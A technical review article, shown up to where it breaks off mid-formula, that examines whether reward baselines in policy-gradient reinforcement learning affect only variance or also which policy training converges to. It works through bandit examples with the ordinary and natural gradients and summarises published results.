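# Do baselines change what policy-gradient training converges to, or only its variance?

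## Background: policy gradients, baselines and three ways a result can differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to collect more reward. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the parameters of the *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. They use the observed rewards to estimate which changes to the parameters will increase reward. Engineers use these methods to train robots and game-playing programs, and commonly also to train large language models that have already learned to predict text, with a reward for each response.

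Most practical policy-gradient methods subtract a number, called the *baseline*, from the observed reward before they update the policy. The usual justification is a short proof that if the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and affects only how much individual updates vary around that average. The proof is correct, but since 2020 several groups have argued that it does not settle what training converges to.

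### The update

The simplest setting is a *bandit*, a problem with a single state in which each action (or "arm") gives one reward and nothing else follows. In longer problems, the relevant quantity is the *return*, the total reward that follows an action, which in a bandit is just the one reward.

A *softmax policy* for a bandit keeps one adjustable number θ(a), a *logit*, for each arm, and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits:

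π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_c exp θ(c)

The goal is to maximise the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a). Its gradient is Σ r(a) ∇π(a), which looks useless at first, because it involves the reward of every arm and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The way round this is the identity ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). It turns the sum into an average over actions that the policy itself draws:

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[ r(a) ∇log π(a) ]

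The vector ∇log π(a) is the *score*. It points in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. So the agent can draw one action, multiply its reward by its score, and take a step in that direction, and on average it will climb the true gradient. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The reward enters only as a number, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses, so it can come from a simulator, a human-preference model or any other black box. With a baseline b and a step size α, the update is

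θ ← θ + α (r(a) − b) ∇log π(a)

For a softmax policy, the score is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the sampled arm a and −π(c) for the logit of every other arm c. The update multiplies the score by r(a) − b, so the sampled arm becomes more probable if r(a) − b is positive and less probable if it is negative, even if it is the best arm.

The usual choice for b is the *value baseline*, the expected return of the current policy in that state. In deep reinforcement learning, a second learned function, the *critic*, estimates it. An action's *advantage* is its return minus this expected return.

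### Why the baseline drops out of the average

Fix the policy and average the baseline's contribution over all the actions it might draw:

E[ b ∇log π(a) ] = b Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so a parameter change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The changes still sum to zero when they are all multiplied by the same baseline. With many states, this argument applies to each state separately, so the baseline can differ between states.

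The key step is pulling b out of the sum, which requires that b not vary with the sampled action. It can still depend on the state, change during training, or even be random. For language-model training, Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, given the prompt, the baseline must be statistically independent of the response it applies to. One popular method that meets this condition has the model write several responses to the same prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the others.

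If the baseline varies with the action, it has to stay inside the sum, which then may not be zero. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that this can bias the gradient. The cancellation can also fail when the responses come from a slightly different copy of the policy. Reweighting each response by the exact ratio of its probabilities under the two policies preserves the cancellation, but Han and Hu show that truncating or clipping those ratios, as practical systems do, breaks it.

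### Four baselines on two arms

Suppose a bandit has a good arm with reward 1 and a bad arm with reward 0. The policy draws the good arm with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is a single logit. The score is 1 − p for the good arm and −p for the bad arm. Training starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, with a step size of 1. With a baseline of −1, drawing the good arm changes the logit by (1 + 1) × 0.5 = +1, and drawing the bad arm changes it by (0 + 1) × (−0.5) = −0.5.

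| Baseline | Update if the good arm comes up | Update if the bad arm comes up | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

The mean is 0.25 every time, consistent with the proof. This mean is the *expected update*. The entry that a particular draw produces is the *sampled update*, and training applies only sampled updates.

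The baseline of 0.5 is the value baseline, since a policy that picks each arm half the time earns 0.5 on average. It removes all the variance, because the logit rises by 0.25 whichever arm is picked. This happens because the value baseline equals the *minimum-variance baseline* at p = 0.5. The two differ at other values of p, and Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) warn in *ABC* that the value baseline can have more variance than no baseline.

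The last two rows, for baselines −1 and 2, matter most for what follows. They have the same mean and variance but opposite effects. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so whichever arm is drawn gains probability, even the bad one. With a baseline of 2, both rewards are below it, so whichever arm is drawn loses probability, even the good one. A baseline of −1 is arithmetically the same as having no baseline and arms that pay 2 and 1, while a baseline of 2 corresponds to arms that pay −1 and −2. The ranking of the arms is the same in both cases, but the update from a single draw has the opposite sign.

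Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, ran experiments on pairs of baselines with equal variance. At a given policy, variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one have the same variance. For example, −1 and 2 have the same variance if the minimum is at 0.5. If training behaves differently under the two baselines, the variance at that policy cannot be the reason.

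### The loop between sampling and updating

The zero-mean proof holds the policy fixed, but in training each sampled update changes the policy, and the changed policy draws the next sample. In ordinary supervised learning, a noisy step doesn't affect the later training examples. When a policy is trained *on-policy*, that is, on actions it draws itself, a noisy step can change the data it learns from next. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, describe training as a closed loop and conclude that preserving the expected gradient does not preserve the probability distribution of the learning process.

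The two-arm example shows this by the second update. After the first update, baselines −1 and 2 have produced the same spread of policies, with half of the runs at θ = 1 and half at θ = −0.5. In the runs at θ = −0.5, the good arm's probability has fallen to 0.38, so the next draw has a 62% chance of being the bad arm. That draw lowers the good arm's probability to 0.29 under baseline −1 but raises it to 0.56 under baseline 2. Across all branches, the policy favours the bad arm after two updates in 31% of runs under baseline −1, 19% under baseline 2, and none under a fixed baseline of 0 or 0.5.

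Over two updates, even the logit's average movement depends on the baseline. The expected update from any given policy is exactly p(1 − p) whatever the baseline, but different baselines lead to different policies after the first update, so the expected second update can differ. In total, the logit rises by 0.496 on average with baseline 0.5 and by 0.466 with baseline −1 or 2.

Some of the gap between 31% and 19% could still be a variance effect, because at p = 0.38 the variances of baselines −1 and 2 are no longer equal (0.62 against 0.45). Chung and colleagues address this by recomputing the minimum-variance baseline at every training step and shifting it up or down by a fixed amount, so that the two shifted baselines have equal variance at any given policy.

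If the agent could compute the expected update exactly, every baseline would give the same training path, as Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. Baselines therefore change the path only through sampling. Their effect should shrink when each update averages over many independent draws, because the sampled update is then closer to the expected one.

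### The natural policy gradient

Much of the dispute concerns a variant of REINFORCE called the *natural policy gradient*. The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. This suits a softmax policy poorly, because moving a logit by 1 changes the probabilities a lot when p is near 0.5 and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1. The natural gradient instead measures the step by how far the action probabilities move. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average over actions of the score times its own transpose. For a softmax policy with one logit per arm, the logit of the arm that came up moves by α(r(a) − b)/π(a), and the other logits stay put. In the two-arm example this amounts to dividing each update by p(1 − p), so at p = 0.5 every update in the table becomes four times as large. The baseline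 still cancels on average, since the rescaling depends only on the current policy. But suppose that p has dropped to 0.01 and the baseline is −1. When the bad arm comes up again, the ordinary update lowers the logit by only 0.01, while the natural update lowers it by 1.01. Because its steps don't shrink in this way, the natural gradient converges much faster when gradients are exact, but the same property can be a liability when they are sampled.

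### Three senses of "a different result"

The claim that two baselines lead to different results could mean at least three things, each of which would need different evidence.

It could mean that the baselines have *different endpoints*. An endpoint is a policy on which training could settle if it ran forever. For example, training might always settle on the good arm under one baseline but have a positive probability of settling on the bad arm under another. Only a mathematical argument about the limit can establish such a difference, because no simulation runs forever.

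It could mean that the baselines have *different odds* of reaching the same endpoints. For example, 10 runs in 100 might settle on the bad arm with one baseline and 30 in 100 with another. The choice of baseline would then still matter a great deal to a practitioner, even though neither makes a new endpoint possible.

Or it could mean that the baselines have *different stopping points*, so that the policies differ when training ends, regardless of how they would have changed with more training. The two-arm calculation above shows such a difference after two updates. In a larger example, Liu and colleagues train one softmax policy on a pair of three-arm bandits that share a best arm, and compare three ways of centring the reward over 4,000 paired runs. After 100 updates, the policies under the three schemes are in sharply different regions, although all three converge to the same arm in the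 long run.

These claims are not equally strong. A change in the list of endpoints also changes the odds, since some endpoint has become possible or impossible. A difference at the stopping point implies neither change. The weaker claim is easy to mistake for the stronger because a permanently stuck run and a slow run can look identical on a plot. Chung and colleagues report that ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline can stay stuck near the wrong arm in simulation, but they also prove that it eventually reaches the right arm on their two-arm bandit.

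The learning rate can produce the same appearance. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) examines a bandit with two nearly equal top arms and several much worse ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, the policy in effect picks one of the top two at random, and that arm's probability is close to 1 by the time the bad arms have become negligible. A run that picks the slightly worse arm looks finished, but it has become a two-arm problem in which the better arm starts with a probability close to 0.

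### Who holds which view

The textbook view is that a baseline changes only the variance. Bista tells students that an action-independent baseline "only changes the variance of the estimator", and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) teaches the same. Liu and colleagues trace this view to Williams's original paper, Weaver and Tao (2001) and Greensmith and colleagues (2004). It is a theorem about one update from one policy, but extending it to training requires assuming that only the mean and variance of the updates affect where training goes. Much of the theory of stochastic optimisation makes roughly that assumption, so it is a reasonable starting point.

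Chung and colleagues and Mei and colleagues argue that a baseline can change the endpoint of training, meaning the final policy. Their central results concern the natural policy gradient, which without a baseline has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm. Mei and colleagues prove that with the value baseline and a suitably controlled learning rate, the algorithm reaches the best policy with probability 1.

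Liu and colleagues argue that baselines change the path of training but not the policy it converges to. They prove this for ordinary REINFORCE on bandits with one strictly best arm, at any fixed step size, both without a baseline and with two versions of the value baseline. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment* (2026) supports the same view by proving convergence to the best arm for any baseline that depends only on the past and meets a stated condition.

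The theorems on the second and third views do not contradict one another, because they are about different algorithms. The two camps can still disagree about which algorithm is the better guide to the methods practitioners run, and about how much a guarantee of eventual convergence matters when every real training run stops early.

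## The view that a baseline changes only the variance

The proof that the baseline term has zero mean covers one update from one fixed policy. Two further arguments extend the textbook view to a whole training run. The first uses a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy, in which the baseline appears only in the variance term. The second shows that if the steps are small enough, or if each step averages enough samples, training follows the exact gradient, which doesn't depend on the baseline. Both arguments are sound, but whether they apply depends on the algorithm and on how close the policy is to always choosing the same action.

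### How the variance account took shape

Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace baselines to Richard Sutton, who in 1984 tested a "reinforcement comparison" term and proposed setting it to the average reward. Sutton argued that the term should speed up learning when rewards are unbalanced, but he gave no analytical reason for choosing the average.

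Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an action-independent baseline does not change the average update. He acknowledged that the theorem holds for every such baseline and so gives no reason to prefer one over another, although simulations had convinced him that an adaptive baseline can make learning much faster.

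Later authors cite this paper for the variance account, but Williams did not quite hold that view. He wrote that results on the long-run behaviour of his algorithms were "not yet available", and he described a case with two actions, a reward r of 0 or 1, no baseline and one adjustable parameter p, the probability of the first action. With learning rate α, drawing the first action raises p by αr(1 − p), and drawing the second lowers it by αrp. On average p moves towards the better action, yet the algorithm has a nonzero probability of settling on the worse one. Williams compared it to a random walk that drifts towards one of two absorbing barriers and sometimes hits the other. He conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms in general behave this way, and that the baseline affects the probability of the bad outcome, which he expected to be "comfortably small".

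This algorithm is a natural policy gradient under an older name, because its learning rate contains the factor p(1 − p), the inverse of the Fisher information for a choice between two actions. Williams's exception is therefore the same kind of case as the examples that Chung and colleagues published almost thirty years later.

Peter Dayan began the analysis of how baselines affect variance in 1990, when he worked out the least-variance baseline for two actions, which was not the average reward. Weaver and Tao took up the harder case of tasks that run indefinitely. They first corrected a 1998 paper in which Marbach and Tsitsiklis said that any baseline other than the average reward biases the gradient by an amount proportional to its distance from the average. Weaver and Tao pointed out that the constant of proportionality is zero, so there is no bias. They then proved that the constant baseline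 with the least variance approaches the policy's long-run average reward as the discount factor (the weight on later rewards) approaches 1 and the number of samples grows. In a three-state test problem, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99.

Weaver and Tao also trained controllers for the acrobot, a simulated gymnast on a high bar, in groups of 100. With an average-reward baseline, all but a few controllers reached an average reward just above 1.2, matching the best hand-written controller. Without a baseline, controllers reached such policies far less reliably. The acrobot's reward is the height of its tip above the lowest point, which is never negative, so without a baseline every update favoured whatever the controller had just done. Subtracting the average changed the sign of many updates as well as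 their spread, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from lower variance.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter generalized this account in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (2004; conference version 2001) by treating the baseline as a *control variate*, a standard device for estimating averages from samples. Suppose we want the average of f and know the exact average of another quantity φ that rises and falls with f. Averaging f − φ over the samples and adding back the known average of φ gives the same answer on average, with less noise. The baseline times the score is such a φ, and its known average is zero. Greensmith and colleagues concluded that one may choose the baseline "with consideration for the variance minimization alone".

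That conclusion is right for the procedure Greensmith and colleagues analysed. Their algorithm runs a fixed policy for many steps and produces one estimate of the gradient. Because the policy is fixed, the baseline cannot affect the data. It affects only how many steps a good estimate takes. They also proposed a version that adjusts the baseline while the gradient estimate is still accumulating, and they left its convergence as an open question.

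This view has since spread to settings where the policy changes after every few samples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* is one of the recent textbooks that teach it. Its author says the book contains no original scientific claims, so it is a fair sample of what the field regards as settled. Researchers who use policy gradients for other purposes also adopt this view. *A Probabilistic Approach to Trajectory-Based Optimal Experimental Design* (Attia, 2026) plans routes for moving sensors with a REINFORCE-style gradient and describes the optimal baseline as being "for variance reduction".

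### The baseline with the least variance

The variance of a sampled update with step size 1 is E[(r − b)² ‖∇log π‖²] minus the squared length of the true gradient. Only the first part contains b. Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline:

b* = E[ r ‖∇log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² ]

The variance-minimizing baseline b* is an average of the returns, with each action weighted by its probability times the squared length of its score. With several states, the same formula applies within each state. Greensmith and colleagues also show that, in a single state, any other baseline b adds variance equal to (b − b*)² times the expected squared length of the score.

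The value baseline is the plain average of the returns, with no weighting by score length. It differs from the minimum-variance baseline b* because some actions move the parameters further than others. In the two-arm bandit with rewards 1 and 0, suppose the good arm's probability p has risen to 0.9. The score is 0.1 for the good arm and −0.9 for the bad arm, so drawing the bad arm moves the logit nine times as far for the same value of r − b. The minimum-variance baseline must therefore be much closer to the bad arm's reward than to the good arm's. The formula gives b* = 1 − p = 0.1, whereas the value baseline is p = 0.9.

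Using the value baseline here gives 64 times the variance of using no baseline. With the value baseline, the logit changes by 0.01 when the good arm comes up and by 0.81 when the bad arm does, so the variance is 0.0576. With no baseline, the changes are 0.1 and 0, and the variance is 0.0009. In this bandit, the value baseline reduces variance only while p is below two thirds.

Chung and colleagues give a general formula for the gap between the minimum-variance baseline and the value baseline: the covariance between reward and squared score length, divided by the expected squared score length. The two baselines coincide when the covariance is zero, and Greensmith and colleagues likewise call the average value a good choice if reward and squared score length are nearly independent. During training the covariance tends to become negative, because high-reward actions become likely and likely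 actions have short scores. The value baseline is then higher than the minimum-variance one.

Practitioners commonly use the value baseline even though it does not minimise variance, which is a problem for the view that only variance matters. The natural reply is that the variance-minimising baseline b* is hard to compute. Chung and colleagues agree that computing it would usually be infeasible in larger problems, although Greensmith and colleagues proposed a way to learn it from data and reported improvements in preliminary experiments.

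### The improvement from one update

The stronger case for the variance view comes from optimisation theory. Call the expected reward J *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance that the parameters move. If an update moves the parameters by αg, where g is the sampled gradient, then

J(θ + αg) ≥ J(θ) + α ∇J·g − (Lα²/2) ‖g‖²

The term α ∇J·g is the gain if J were a straight slope, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away. Now average over the possible draws. The mean of g is ∇J, and the mean of ‖g‖² is ‖∇J‖² plus the variance, so

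E[J(θ + αg)] − J(θ) ≥ (α − Lα²/2) ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) Var[g]

Chung and colleagues set out to challenge the account based on this bound from the optimisation literature. The baseline does not affect ∇J or L, so it enters the bound only through Var[g]. Two baselines with the same variance therefore get the same guarantee.

In the two-arm bandit, J is p and L is about 0.096. At p = 0.5 with a step size of 1, the bound guarantees an expected gain of at least 0.060 for the value baseline and at least 0.032 for baselines of −1 and 2. The actual gains are 0.062 for the value baseline and 0.054 for the other two. So the variance account is right that −1 and 2 give the same expected improvement on the first update, although they differ in which arm becomes more likely after a given draw.

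The bound also guarantees a positive gain when the step size α is below 2/(L(1 + ρ)), where ρ = Var[g]/‖∇J‖² is the noise-to-signal ratio. At p = 0.5, baselines of −1 and 2 both give ρ = 9, so the limit on α is about 2, compared with about 21 without noise. A baseline with lower variance therefore allows larger steps and faster training, which is the practical benefit that textbooks describe.

Adding up the bound over T updates gives a statement about the whole run. If the variance never exceeds some number V and α is at most 1/L, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

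2(J_max − J_start)/(αT) + LαV

where J_max is the highest achievable reward. As training continues, the first term vanishes and the second remains. A lower-variance baseline makes the remainder smaller.

That result is about training, but it concerns only the size of the gradient, which is small wherever a softmax policy is nearly deterministic. In the two-arm bandit the gradient is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001. A run that has settled on the bad arm therefore satisfies the inequality just as one that has settled on the good arm does. Even when every assumption holds, the inequality cannot rule out that one baseline leads to the wrong arm more often than another.

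### Small steps and large batches

The second argument does address where training goes. If the gradient were exact, 10 updates with a step size of 1 would cover roughly the same ground as 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01, since the number of updates times the step size is 10 in each case. The total noise differs, though. Each update adds an error with mean zero and variance α²Var[g], so the errors partly cancel, and after n updates their total has a variance of about nα²Var[g].

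In the two-arm bandit with a baseline of −1, the variance at p = 0.5 is 0.5625. If we assume for simplicity that it stays there, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 2.4 after 10 updates of size 1. The exact gradient would move the logit from 0 to only about 1.9 over the same amount of training, which is less than one standard deviation of the error. After 1,000 updates of size 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and nearly every run ends close to the exact path. Averaging 100 draws in each of the 10 large updates also reduces the standard deviation to about 0.24, using the same total of 1,000 draws.

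As the step size shrinks towards zero, with the total amount of training held fixed, the accumulated error vanishes and the policy follows the continuous path whose velocity is ∇J. That path is the same for every baseline, so any difference between baselines of −1 and 2 must disappear. This is the best argument for the textbook view, because it covers the direction of the updates as well as their spread. Defenders of the view can say that the baseline effects in small bandit examples come from large, single-sample steps, and that careful training would remove them.

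Some of the critics' own data also support this argument. Chung and colleagues ran the natural policy gradient on the two-arm bandit with a baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 of the 100 runs ended on the bad arm. Smaller steps helped, as the argument predicts, but the comparison is not quite clean because 200 small steps also amount to less training than 200 large ones.

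The argument requires the total amount of training to be fixed. A step size small enough for 1,000 updates may be too large for a million, because errors accumulate. For training that runs forever, the classical approach shrinks the step size over time, slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares sum to a finite number. If the variance is bounded, the total noise is then finite, and the noise still to come eventually becomes negligible.

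### The assumptions near a deterministic policy

The two arguments assume a smooth objective, a variance that is bounded at every policy, and small steps or many samples. These assumptions are easy to satisfy when p is around 0.5 but harder when the policy almost always chooses the bad arm. The table shows the sampled gradient in that case with a baseline of −1, before multiplication by the step size.

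| Probability of the good arm | Ordinary gradient: mean | Ordinary gradient: variance | Natural gradient: mean | Natural gradient: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.039 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 1 | 4,000 |

The objective J is a smooth function of the logit everywhere and is almost flat near a deterministic policy, but natural-gradient steps do not shrink as J flattens. At p = 0.01, the first-order gain from a natural-gradient step is 0.0099α, while the curvature term in the bound is about 19α², so the bound guarantees an improvement only if α is below about 0.0005. At p = 0.001 the limit is about 0.000005, and no fixed step size satisfies the bound at every policy.

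The bound also gets weaker for the ordinary gradient, because ρ rises to 400 at p = 0.01, the same ratio as for the natural gradient. But here this is mostly because the bound is loose: it uses a single value of L for all policies, which overstates the curvature near the corner. By direct calculation, a step size of 1 raises the expected reward from 0.0100 to 0.0105.

The same calculation for the natural gradient shows why an average improvement can be misleading. From p = 0.01, the expected reward rises to 0.0136, a larger gain than for the ordinary gradient. But the entire gain comes from the one run in a hundred that draws the good arm, where p rises to almost 1. In the other 99, p falls to 0.0037, compared with 0.0099 for the ordinary gradient.

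**Bounded variance.** For a softmax policy with bounded rewards and a bounded baseline, the ordinary gradient estimate has bounded variance because the policy's score has bounded length. Greensmith and colleagues explicitly assume a bounded score. The variance of the natural gradient estimate is unbounded, since it grows roughly as 1/p. Chung and colleagues identify this as the point where standard convergence results stop applying to the natural gradient. In the two-arm bandit, only the baseline b* avoids this problem, because it gives zero variance at every p.

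The assumption does not always hold for ordinary REINFORCE, because the result depends on the softmax. For continuous actions, a common choice is a Gaussian policy, which draws the action y from a normal distribution with adjustable mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score for the mean is (y − μ)/σ², which is typically about 1/σ in size, so the variance of the gradient estimate can grow without limit as σ shrinks. Williams avoided this by multiplying the learning rate by σ². With that correction and rewards that are never negative, he found that a baseline of zero could make σ shrink to zero before μ had reached a local maximum of the reward. In his experience, an adaptive baseline could make "a big difference in qualitative behavior".

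For the ordinary gradient, a step size that is small at one softmax policy is small at all of them. With α = 0.01 and a baseline of −1, one draw moves the two-arm logit by at most 0.02. With the natural gradient and the same α and baseline, drawing a good arm that has probability 0.001 moves the logit by 20. The small-step argument therefore applies to the ordinary gradient over any fixed amount of training, but the natural gradient needs ever smaller step sizes as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

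Large batches can fail with both algorithms. At p = 0.01, a batch of 100 draws contains no draw of the good arm 37% of the time. With a baseline of −1, every draw in such a batch pushes the policy further towards the bad arm, so averaging them does not help. A batch is large enough only if it is much larger than 1/p, and p can fall during training while the batch size usually stays fixed. At p = 0.01, the resulting mistake is about a hundred times larger under the natural gradient.

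## The view that a baseline can decide which policy is reached

Near a deterministic policy, the natural gradient breaks the assumptions behind the variance account. This removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training ever fails to reach the best arm, or that baselines matter other than through variance. Chung and colleagues show, first in simulation and then by proof, that some baselines can leave a bandit policy on the wrong arm forever, and that variance does not determine which baselines do this.

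### Three arms with matched variance

Chung and colleagues rely on the equal-variance control described earlier, which compares the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε, where b* is the minimum-variance baseline for the current policy. The bound on improvement is the same for both, so if one leads to worse policies, the cause must be something the bound leaves out.

The variances are matched at each policy. They may differ once two runs have reached different policies, but by then the baselines have already caused the runs to separate.

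The main experiment uses three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The logits start at 0, 3 and 5, which puts 0.6% of the probability on the best arm, 11.8% on the middle arm and 87.6% on the worst. Training uses the natural gradient with a step size of 0.025 and one of four baselines: b* − 1/2, b*, b* + 1/2, or the value baseline. Each baseline gets 15 runs.

With b* − 1/2, the policies quickly became nearly deterministic, and some settled on the middle arm. Some runs with b* also ended there. Every run with b* + 1/2 or the value baseline ended on the best arm, though some with b* + 1/2 took a long time. So b* − 1/2 and b* + 1/2 gave different results despite having equal variance, and b*, which has the least variance, did worse than b* + 1/2.

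### Committal and non-committal updates

This happens because the natural-gradient rule moves the logit of the sampled arm by α(r(a) − b)/π(a). With a low baseline, most rewards are above it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat its last action, good or bad. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, most rewards are below it, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat its last action, which they call *non-committal* behaviour.

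The division by π(a) makes the policy commit to an arm quickly. Once an arm has nearly all the probability, π(a) is close to 1, so each further draw moves its logit by about α(r(a) − b). If that amount stays above a positive constant, the logit grows steadily and the probability of every other arm shrinks exponentially. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) later quantified this idea as the committal rate.

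To see where a run can get stuck, then, one has to look at the baseline near each corner, meaning near the policy that always picks one particular arm. For the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline weights each reward by one over the arm's probability:

b* = Σ [r(a)/π(a)] / Σ [1/π(a)]

Rare arms get most of the weight in this average. At the start of the experiment the best arm is by far the rarest, so b* is about 0.98. If a run has instead moved 99% of its probability to the middle arm and split the rest evenly, the best and worst arms are equally rare. Then b* is about 0.50, halfway between their rewards of 1 and 0 and below the middle arm's reward of 0.7. The table shows how much one draw of the middle arm changes its logit in each case.

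| Baseline | At the start | Middle arm at 99% | Did any of the 15 runs end on the middle arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b* − 1/2 | +0.047 | +0.018 | Yes |
| b* | −0.059 | +0.005 | Yes |
| b* + 1/2 | −0.165 | −0.008 | No |
| Value baseline | +0.129 | +0.00005 | No |

The outcomes match the column for the middle arm at 99%, not the column for the start. The value baseline initially encourages the middle arm more than the other baselines do. But as the middle arm takes over, the expected return approaches that arm's reward of 0.7, so the difference between reward and baseline almost vanishes and the updates barely push the policy further toward that arm.

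Chung and colleagues instead attribute the value baseline's success to optimism, because it tends to be higher than b* as training goes on. That is not true at the start of this experiment, where the value baseline is 0.09 and b* is 0.98. The fading push near the corner is a better explanation, and it agrees with the later analysis in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, which argues that the value baseline makes updates less aggressive.

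The formula also explains why the failed runs ended on the middle arm even though they started with almost all their probability on the worst one. Near the worst arm's corner, b* lies between 0.7 and 1, so b* − 1/2 is at least 0.2. The worst arm pays 0, which is below this baseline, so each draw of it lowers its probability.

However, adding 1/2 to b* does not guarantee that the policy avoids getting stuck on the middle arm. When the policy puts nearly all its probability on that arm, b* is approximately the worst arm's share of the remaining probability. If that share is less than a fifth, b* + 1/2 falls below 0.7 and the policy can get stuck again. None of the simulated runs got stuck this way, but Chung and colleagues have no theorem that rules it out.

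Fifteen runs per baseline is a small sample, so they repeated the experiment with 40. Many runs with b* − 1/2 ended on the wrong arm, as did some with b*, while b* + 1/2 succeeded reliably. The value baseline also succeeded, but so slowly that they trained it for twice as many steps. When the initial policy instead put about 49% probability on each of the two inferior arms, the pattern was the same but fewer runs failed. When it gave all three arms equal probability, b* and the value baseline both did very well, b* − 1/2 still failed in some runs, and b* + 1/2 found the best arm every time but with more variable returns. They add that small learning rates also weaken the effect.

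The dramatic version of the experiment therefore depends on an initial policy that almost never picks the best arm. From a neutral start, only the low baseline still fails. In these plots, a run counts as failed if its expected reward has not reached 0.9 by the end of training, so only a proof can distinguish stuck runs from very slow ones.

### The two-arm trap

The proof again uses the two-arm bandit with rewards 1 and 0, where p is the good arm's probability and θ is its logit. Under the natural gradient, drawing the good arm changes θ by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the bad arm changes it by αb/(1 − p).

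Suppose the baseline is −1, the step size is 0.5 and the starting logit is −1 (p = 0.269). This is equivalent to using no baseline on arms with rewards of 2 and 1, so anyone who trains with positive rewards and no baseline is in the same situation.

If the first draw is the bad arm, θ falls by 0.5/0.731 = 0.68, and the good arm's probability drops to 0.157. If the next draw is also the bad arm, the probability drops to 0.093. The table shows a run that keeps drawing the bad arm.

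| Draw | Good arm's logit before the draw | Good arm's probability | Fall in the logit if the bad arm comes up | Chance that every draw up to and including this one is the bad arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.269 | 0.68 | 0.731 |
| 2 | −1.68 | 0.157 | 0.59 | 0.617 |
| 3 | −2.28 | 0.093 | 0.55 | 0.559 |
| 4 | −2.83 | 0.056 | 0.53 | 0.528 |
| 5 | −3.36 | 0.034 | 0.52 | 0.510 |
| 6 | −3.88 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 0.500 |
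| 10 | −5.90 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.486 |

The last column levels off at about 0.48 rather than falling to zero. This is the probability that the run never draws the good arm. It can happen even though every draw has a positive chance of picking that arm, because those chances shrink too fast. Each bad draw lowers the logit by at least 0.5, so the good arm's probability soon falls by about 40% per draw, and its probabilities over an infinite sequence of bad draws add up to only 0.66.

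Yet the expected update favours the good arm at every point along the way. On average, θ changes by

p × α(1 − b)/p + (1 − p) × αb/(1 − p) = α

which is +0.5 at every policy and for every baseline. After 20 bad draws in a row, the good arm's probability is about 1 in 90,000. Drawing it would raise the logit by about 90,000, and drawing the bad arm lowers it by 0.5. The average is still +0.5, but almost no run ever gets the enormous correction that keeps it there. In the words of Chung and colleagues, the iterates reach the best policy in expectation but not "almost surely", that is, not with probability 1. It is the expected logit that goes the right way. The expected reward never gets above 0.52 in this example, because at least 48% of runs stay at 0.

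The risk is higher than 0.48, because runs that start well can also get stuck. If the first draw is the good arm, the logit rises to 2.7 and p to 0.94. The next draw then has a 6% chance of being the bad arm. If it is, the natural gradient divides the update by that 6%, so the logit drops by 8.1 and p falls to 0.005. The run then has about a 99% chance of never drawing the good arm again.

With a baseline of 0.5, drawing either arm moves the policy toward the good arm. Drawing the good arm raises θ by 0.25/p and drawing the bad arm raises it by 0.25/(1 − p), so θ rises by more than 0.25 with every draw. In every run, the first 100 draws raise it from −1 to at least 24. The same reasoning applies to any constant baseline strictly between the two rewards.

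Proposition 1 in the paper generalises the trap. For any constant baseline below 0, any fixed step size and any starting point, there is a positive probability that the policy draws the bad arm forever. When the starting logit θ₀ is 0 or less, this probability is at least

(1 − e^θ₀) (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

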